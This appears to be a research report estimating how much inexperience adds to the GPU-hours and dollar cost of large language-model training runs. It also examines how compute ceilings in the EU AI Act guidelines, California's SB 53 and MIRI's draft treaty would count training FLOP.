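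Cloud companies also offer tuning. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* claims an MFU above 60% for dense Llama models on Blackwell chips, with every setting documented, and a 2.11-fold gain for the 70-billion-parameter version. Lambda rents out GPUs, so this is advertising, though 60% isn't dramatically higher than the 54% that NVIDIA's software reached on H100s. The size of the 2.11-fold gain depends on how poor the starting configuration was.

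Outside engineers can help less when the fault is in the customer's own code, as it was for most of ByteDance's illegal memory accesses. Hugging Face also restarted SmolLM3's training because of a fault in its own software that no cloud provider's hardware tests would have found.

### Hiring people who have done it

A newcomer doesn't need many people. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, given enough computing power. The estimate comes from a team with years of practice and probably assumes people with similar experience.

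In Tay's account, Reka's staff brought intuition from their previous jobs but built everything else from scratch. Reka had too little computing power to test its choices systematically at each model size, so the staff changed many things at once and relied on that intuition. Tay credits it for getting strong models out of very few trial runs, and says Reka matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year.

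Practical knowledge transferred much less well. Tay had trained large models on Google's TPUs for years but was new to NVIDIA's software, PyTorch, and everyday tools such as git and Docker. Tay could have used Google's public training code, but it had little support outside the company, and colleagues who hadn't worked there would have struggled with it.

Google's infrastructure had also shielded Tay from failures. Tay once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never crashed. Tay suspects this was due to Google's hardware team rather than the chips. Someone can therefore train large models at a leading lab for years and learn very little about keeping a job running, because another team does it. For a newcomer worried about goodput, an engineer from that team may be the more valuable hire.

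People hired for their experience can also leave. Tay returned to Google DeepMind after a year and a half away, having learned a lot about infrastructure outside Google (*Returning to Google DeepMind*). Most of xAI's founders also left the company.

Some of this experience reaches newcomers through suppliers. When a supplier hires an expert, every customer benefits, including those who could never have hired that person themselves. Amazon, for example, hired the person who led Google's work on running PyTorch natively on TPUs to do the same for its Trainium chips. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, tested the result for a couple of weeks and liked it, but they ran into bugs and found the software far less mature than NVIDIA's.

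### AI agents as training engineers

AI agents are the newest substitute for experienced engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

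Monitoring is similar to the work in which newcomers lose the most. Even an agent of modest ability could shorten the night and weekend outages on Solar Open's cluster by watching the job around the clock. But the 79% figure is an average over tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, on systems that OpenAI built, and some of those tasks may have been easy.

Agents can also improve the training code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran an early test of agents against human experts in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, and one agent wrote a faster Triton kernel than any of the humans. METR (2026) later examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In four records between late 2025 and early 2026, an agent shares credit with a person, and two of those records came from better kernels. All four agents were custom systems built by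 specialised teams for this kind of research, so a newcomer could not simply have subscribed to them.

A July estimate by METR (2026) was less encouraging. It put the cost of human labour at very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement in NanoGPT. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR obtained a preliminary measure of their contribution, the "expenditure horizon", of between $0 and $3,000.

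That may understate what agents can do for a beginner. Contestants had already set about 70 records, so the easy gains in NanoGPT were gone, whereas a careful reader of the code can find a mistake like Upstage's with number formats. Agents are also improving quickly. On OpenAI tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

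SIGMA provides the most direct evidence from a real run. A language model helped Microsoft Research find the causes of the run's uneven speed, one of which ByteDance already knew about. Microsoft's engineers therefore learned from the model something that others already knew, which is the help a first-time team needs most.

### Whether agents narrow the gap

There are good reasons to expect the leading laboratories to gain more. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, argues that companies that develop the strongest models can use them internally first. These companies also use AI more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. By June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was generating more than 50 times as much text and code with AI as in November 2025.

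Anyone who can afford a large run can also afford to use agents heavily. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, ten engineers would spend $24,000 a day, about the cost of one hour on a cluster the size of Beam's.

Newcomers also have more to gain. Eliminating every interruption would raise output by 11% for a team at 90% goodput and by 30% for a team at 77%. If agents made both teams equally good at recovering from failures, most of the difference between Beam and MAI-Base-1 would disappear. Newcomers also benefit when suppliers use agents. Chen and Patel credit agentic coding with speeding up Amazon's work on its Trainium software, which every customer receives.

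It is unclear how these effects balance. Asked a hypothetical survey question about research in general, OpenAI's median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents, which implies that the agents make the remaining chips about 1.4 times as useful. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's data include no controlled comparison with competitors, and there seems to be no published test of agents on a first-time team's large run. Agents probably narrow the gap in goodput, where good practice is well documented, and help less with a new design on a new chip, where few people have written anything down.

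### What only practice teaches

The strongest objection to all these routes is that people learn much of the skill by training models and can't fully write it down. Tay's intuition about which settings to try is an example. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains once a year.

The SmolLM3 story supports a weaker version of the objection. Experience shortened the search for the causes of the faults but did not prevent them, and Hugging Face says that even a team that has trained a dozen models will find new ones. Once the team had found the causes, it could explain each in a few paragraphs, so that knowledge was tacit only until someone wrote it up. But a guide can't give a newcomer the judgement to suspect the right component first when the fault is new.

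New chips make some of this experience obsolete, as NVIDIA's engineers found when they moved DeepSeek-V3 from H100s to GB200s. This reduces the veterans' lead, but it also hurts newcomers, because public software and guides are weakest just after a chip comes out. A first-time team that can choose might do better on chips that have been on the market for a year or two. Teams that waited until the H100's second year got the large gains from NVIDIA's software improvements without having to do that work themselves.

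The leaders also keep some of their tools private. If a laboratory publishes only a description of its recovery system, a newcomer knows what to build but still has to write the code and test it on thousands of chips. Testing at that scale is expensive and hard to do before the first large run.

The estimate that inexperience multiplies GPU-hours by 1.2 to 1.8 already describes teams that copied and rented much of their experience. Reflection started from public software, and Apertus could turn to its suppliers' engineers, so the availability of such help is no reason to lower the estimate. Better agents might reduce the multiplier for the next newcomer. A newcomer without any of this help would probably be closer to the factor of 2.7 for a badly prepared team.

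## How much does inexperience add to the cost of reaching a compute ceiling?

At late-2026 rental prices, an experienced team training a dense model on H100s would pay about $23 million to reach 10^25 FLOP. If inexperience multiplies the GPU-hours by 1.4, a capable newcomer would pay about $32 million. The extra cost would be under $1 million for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and over $90 million for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

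Each of those three levels appears in a law or a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Only the draft treaty sets a ceiling in the strict sense, because the two laws impose duties on developers of large models but don't forbid training them.

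### The price of an H100-hour

At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a team with 40% MFU and 90% goodput needs 7.8 million GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP and pays $15.6 million. A team with 20% MFU and 75% goodput needs 18.7 million GPU-hours and pays $37.4 million, or 2.4 times as much.

H100s now cost more than that. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 an hour on 28 November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised rate in mid-October at $3.53, well above what customers paid in completed rentals. Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

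The calculations below use $2.95. The experienced team's run would cost $21 million at the October transaction price and 1.6 times as much, $35 million, at Nebius's list price. A newcomer could therefore lose more money by overpaying for GPUs than by using them inefficiently, although anyone renting thousands of GPUs for months would presumably negotiate a discount.

### Three ceilings

| Ceiling | Experienced team (40% MFU, 90% goodput) | Capable newcomer (1.4 times the hours) | Low-utilization team (20% MFU, 75% goodput) |
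|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.78 million GPU-hours, $2.3 million | 1.1 million, $3.2 million | 1.9 million, $5.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 million GPU-hours, $23 million | 10.9 million, $32 million | 18.7 million, $55 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 78 million GPU-hours, $230 million | 109 million, $322 million | 187 million, $552 million |

The costs in each column rise in proportion to the ceiling because the table holds utilization constant. In practice, a higher ceiling requires more chips, and more chips mean more frequent failures. To finish in 30 days, the experienced team would need about 1,100 H100s for 10^24 FLOP, 11,000 for 10^25 and 108,000 for 10^26. At the per-chip failure rate of Llama 3's run, these runs would stop about every 47 hours, every 4.7 hours and every 28 minutes.

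The multiplier of 1.4 is therefore probably too high for the lowest ceiling. In the earlier example, poor preparation raised the bill by only about a tenth on 1,000 chips. For the highest ceiling, 1.4 is probably too low. With a failure every 28 minutes of running time, ten-minute restarts alone would take up about a quarter of the schedule, and few newcomers restart that fast. A newcomer could avoid some of these delays by using fewer chips for longer, but on 20,000 H100s even the experienced team's run to 10^26 would take over five months.

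### One factor at a time

The low-utilization team pays 2.4 times as much as the experienced one, but much of the difference has little to do with inexperience. The next table starts from the experienced team's $23 million run to 10^25 FLOP and changes one input in each row.

| Change | Cost | Relative to $23 million |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput falls from 90% to 75% | $27.6 million | 1.2 |
| MFU falls from 40% to 20% | $46.0 million | 2.0 |
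| Price rises from $2.95 to $4.50 an hour | $35.1 million | 1.5 |
| Training in 8-bit numbers, 1.6 times as fast | $14.4 million | 0.6 |

Halving MFU adds by far the most cost, but it is also the change least indicative of a team's experience, since Microsoft AI also ended up at 20% on its sparse model. Lost goodput is more typical of newcomers, and it adds $4.6 million in this example.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers saves $8.6 million, based on the 1.6-fold speed-up from NVIDIA's software when training Llama 3 405B. That is nearly as much as the $9.2 million that inexperience adds at a multiplier of 1.4. A first-time team that could safely use 8-bit training might pay less than an experienced team that stuck to 16-bit.

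### Sparse models on newer chips

MAI-Base-1 and Beam are the fair comparison for sparse models on Blackwell-generation chips, where even the experienced team's MFU is near 20%. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 6.5 million GPU-hours at MAI-Base-1's whole-run average of about 425 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, and 8.8 million at Beam's average of about 315 trillion.

EconoTimes gives a late-November price of $10.85 an hour for the B300, the closest match to the chips Reflection used. At that price, the run costs the experienced team $71 million and the newcomer $96 million. The ratio is only 1.35, but the newcomer spends an extra $25 million, compared with $9 million for the dense model on H100s, because each wasted hour costs 3.7 times as much.

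Beam itself illustrates how much the choice of chip matters. Its pretraining used 3.23 million GPU-hours, worth about $35 million at the B300 price, for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On H100s, an experienced team could train a dense model with three times as much computation for $23 million. (Reflection's actual costs are unknown, and a sparse model usually learns more per FLOP, so Beam was not necessarily the worse buy.)

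A first-time team might save money by renting older chips. With NVIDIA's software, a GB200 trains DeepSeek-V3 about 2.85 times as fast as an H100. The closest chip with a quoted rental price is the B200. At late-November prices, it costs 3.2 times as much as an H100, which makes the H100 about 12% cheaper per token. At Nebius's list prices, a B200 costs only 1.9 times as much, which makes the newer chip cheaper by a third. The better choice depends on the contract a team can get, so teams should compare the cost per token of their offers.

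### Trial runs

These bills cover one successful run. A developer also pays for experiments, trial runs and models it never releases, and for most companies these cost more than the final run.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went to final training runs at three developers. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared total research spending, taken from stock-market filings, with the estimated cost of training the models each had released. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by their colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI.

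| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

If a team spent in the same proportions, a $23 million final run would come with another $79 million to $217 million of research. The newcomer's extra $9 million would add 4 to 9% to the combined total. At OpenAI's ratio, skipping one experiment in twenty would save more than $9 million. The number of experiments a newcomer needs may therefore affect its budget more than how well its final run uses the chips.

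The shares are sensitive to assumptions about utilization. Denain and Wu didn't know how efficiently the Chinese companies trained, so they converted FLOP into dollars with an assumed MFU of 15 to 35% for pretraining, a range whose geometric mean is about 23%. If MiniMax's real MFU was 35%, its final runs cost less and their share falls to roughly 15%, while at an MFU of 15% the share rises to roughly 34%.

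The assumption for reinforcement learning is less reliable, since the main text gives a range of 5 to 20% and the appendix gives 1 to 10%. The formula also has no separate term for goodput. The estimates don't measure how efficient MiniMax and Z.ai are, because efficiency is one of the inputs.

### Do newcomers need more trials or fewer?

There is a good argument that a company behind the frontier needs fewer exploratory runs, because it can read what the leaders publish, train on their models' output, or learn that something works and stop exploring the alternatives. Denain and Wu expect such a company to spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share.

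MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research that went into them. Wasting computation in final runs also raises the share, so even a reliable 22.6% would not prove that MiniMax needed fewer experiments. The comparison also doesn't include a first-time team.

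First-time teams probably need fewer experiments on what to train and more rehearsals of the training run itself. A longer test on the full cluster would have caught some of the faults that the SmolLM3 and Apertus teams found only in their real runs. A two-day test on 6,000 H100s looks like good value for a first-time team, since it costs about $850,000, or under 4% of the $23 million run.

An abandoned run costs far more. If a newcomer with a multiplier of 1.4 gives up halfway through its first attempt and then completes a second, it uses 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 times the experienced team's GPU-hours. At 10^25 FLOP, that is $48 million instead of $23 million. Hugging Face's restart of SmolLM3 cost much less because the team noticed the fault early. Nobody publishes how often first attempts fail completely, but if one newcomer in three abandoned its first run halfway, the average cost would rise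 by a sixth.

### Converting waste into delay

Inexperience causes little delay for a team that can afford the extra GPU-hours. On 10,000 H100s, the experienced team would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days and the capable newcomer in about 46.

A team with a fixed budget may have to wait until computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the same rate. The wait is then:

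years of delay = ln(multiplier) / ln(1.49)

| Multiplier | Delay at 49% a year | Range for 66% to 36% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | 4–7 months |
| 1.4 | 10 months | 8–13 months |
| 1.8 | 18 months | 14–23 months |
| 2.4 | 26 months | 21–34 months |
| 2.7 | 30 months | 24–39 months |

So inexperience sets back a capable newcomer with a fixed budget by roughly ten months. The real wait could be much longer or shorter, because prices don't fall smoothly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Making up a factor of 1.4 would have taken almost six years at the slow rate and almost six months at the fast one.

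The 49% also applies to chips that companies buy, while most newcomers rent. Rents rose in 2026, so newcomers that waited through the year for cheaper rentals ended up paying more. In spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had gone up by 40%, and Nebius raised its own price by another 17% in October. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 offers 2.33 times an H100's performance per dollar at purchase prices. At late-November rents, a B300 offers only about 0.6 times an H100's 16-bit peak throughput per dollar.

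The delay is shorter when measured by capability rather than FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms and data improve. At that rate, better methods would make up for a factor of 1.4 in under four months. The draft treaty would largely prevent this, because it also restricts research into better algorithms.

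### When tuning costs more than it saves

Engineers who could reduce the waste also cost money, and their pay doesn't fall when the compute ceiling is lower. Suppose five engineers spend 12 weeks on tuning, the time Microsoft Research took with SIGMA, and each costs $500,000 a year including overheads. The team size and pay are illustrative, but at those figures the work costs about $580,000.

| Ceiling | Waste at a multiplier of 1.4 | Saving if tuning removes half | Saving minus engineers' pay |
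|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $0.92 million | $0.46 million | –$0.12 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $9.2 million | $4.6 million | $4.0 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $92 million | $46 million | $45 million |

The break-even point is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the limit in MIRI's draft. Under that limit, a moderately inefficient newcomer might as well accept the waste. At 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the draft requires no approval, an expert run costs $23,000. The typical waste is about $9,000, roughly what one engineer earns in a week at this rate of pay.

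A badly tuned job is worth fixing even at a low compute ceiling. Training with 10^24 FLOP would cost $11 million at 10% MFU and 75% goodput. SIGMA's engineers started at 10% MFU and roughly doubled it. The same improvement here would save $5.5 million, almost ten times the engineers' pay.

The team also has to avoid renting the full cluster while it tunes. Twelve weeks on 1,100 H100s would cost over $6 million, nearly three times the cost of the experienced team's entire run to 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would cost about $95,000 for the same period, and Microsoft Research used 16 accelerators to rule out SIGMA's worst layouts. AI agents might lower the cost further. At $2,400 a day, the median agent usage among OpenAI's researchers, 12 weeks of agent time would cost about $200,000.

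### What a ceiling counts

The analysis so far has assumed that waste raises the newcomer's costs without using up any of its compute allowance. That holds only if the ceiling counts just the FLOP mathematically needed to train the finished model. A regulator could instead count every operation the chips executed, including recomputation and steps repeated after a failure. It could also multiply chip-hours by peak throughput, which would count idle time as well.

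The table shows how much useful training each rule allows under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. The experienced team does no recomputation and repeats 1% of its steps, about the share of time MAI-Base-1's run spent on repeated steps. The first-time team, with 20% MFU and 75% goodput, recomputes the whole forward pass and discards 10% of the steps it executes.

| What the ceiling counts | Experienced team's model | Newcomer's model |
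|---|---|---|
| FLOP the finished model needed | 10 × 10^24 | 10 × 10^24 |
| Every operation executed | 9.9 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours times peak throughput | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

If the ceiling counts executed operations or chip-hours, the newcomer ends up with a less thoroughly trained model, and spending more money can't make up the difference. A limit on executed operations would be easy to adapt to, since a team can save memory without recomputation and checkpoint more often to lose less work when a run fails. A limit on chip-hours would penalise everything that lowers utilization, including new chips and sparse models.

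### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come close to counting only useful FLOP. Under the guidelines, developers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. They may leave out recomputation, model evaluations, and exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, so most trial runs would not count.

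Synthetic data is an exception to this leniency. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100, so an inexperienced team that generates data wastefully would count more computation toward the threshold than an experienced one.

The guidelines don't cover steps that a team repeats after a failure. Discarded steps contribute nothing to the finished model, so under the general principle they should probably be left out, but one of the two approved methods can easily include them. That method multiplies the number of chips, the duration, the peak throughput and the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". A developer that enters its steady MFU and the full calendar time will count its downtime as training. At 75% goodput, the estimate will be a third too high. That error is 25% of the reported figure, within the 30% that the European Commission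 accepts.

The guidelines never define GPU utilisation, so a newcomer could make a worse mistake. It might enter the percentage of time its GPUs are busy, taken from its dashboard, which can be near 100% when MFU is 20%. It would then overstate its training computation fivefold, and a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to reach the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines' examples use 50%, which is higher than the MFU reported for almost any large run. For one language model that took 370,000 H100-hours, 50% gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while an MFU of 20% would give 2.6 × 10^23.

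### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done". This most naturally includes recomputation and repeated steps, since the chips performed them. A newcomer that recomputes every forward pass would then be able to use only three-quarters of the 10^24 FLOP limit for useful training. The draft leaves many details to later annexes, so negotiators could still exclude these operations.

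The limit applies to each training run separately, so compute used in an abandoned attempt would not count toward the next one. But the definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". If inspectors treated a whole search as one run, a newcomer that tried many settings could reach the limit before it started training its final model.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision, and the draft treaty uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Training in 8-bit numbers therefore saves money but doesn't allow more operations under either limit.

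The draft's approval process could also make inexperience more expensive. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code in advance, and inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body would approve a set of small changes beforehand, but first-time teams change a lot of code during a run, as Reflection did before its relaunch, and some of those changes would probably fall outside the approved set. Each day that 1,100 H100s waited for permission would cost about $77,000, or 3% of the cost of an experienced team's run to 10^24 FLOP.

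### Utilization and enforcement

Inspectors who know only how many chips a team has and how long they have run must assume some level of utilization. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at 100% of peak throughput. At the experienced team's delivered utilization of 36%, they would take five and a half years, and at the low-utilization team's 15%, over 13 years. Assuming peak throughput is sensible for setting a safe limit, because a team that cheats cannot run its chips any faster.

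Counting chip-hours at peak performance works less well for judging a declared run. A first-time team that reaches 15% of peak uses enough chip-hours to do 6.7 times the training it reports if the chips ran at peak, which would give inspectors reason to be suspicious. A dishonest developer could also claim 15% while reaching 36%, which would hide 2.4 times the permitted computation. Access to the code and readings from the chips' hardware counters would make this much harder, although the counters also have errors.

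Optimistic utilization figures also make a ceiling look cheaper to reach than it is. MIRI puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on October 2025 rents for B200s and assume the chips run at 50% of their 8-bit peak. Training a sparse model at 20% of that peak and 90% goodput would cost 2.8 times as much at the same rent, even for an experienced team.

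### Learning more from each FLOP

When a compute ceiling limits a training run, higher MFU still saves time and money but can't improve the model. To do that, the developer has to increase how much the model learns per FLOP. This changes what experienced teams should do as well.

Before tuning, Microsoft AI's redesign of MAI-Base-1 learned about 1.2 times as much per FLOP as the version it replaced, but less per GPU-hour because its MFU was lower. Under a compute ceiling, even a team that could not tune the redesign should probably choose it and pay for the 38% more GPU-hours it would need to reach the ceiling.

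Some improvements would still cost too much. The layout with experts in every layer, which Microsoft AI rejected, would have saved 3% of the computation but made each FLOP about 26% more expensive. On the $71 million run above, that would add $18 million for the equivalent of 3% more computation. A developer would have to be very short of allowance to accept that trade. Avoiding very large batches might be a better trade, since it reduces the training text needed, though it also lowers MFU.

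Newcomers may be further behind on learning per FLOP than on utilization. If methods improve threefold a year, a team whose methods are a year out of date gets the results that current methods would get from a run one-third the size. At a compute ceiling, it could not compensate by training for longer and would have to find better methods. Under the European Commission's way of counting, richer competitors can use as much compute as they like to look for those methods. The draft treaty would limit that advantage by restricting new research and allowing only listed techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP.
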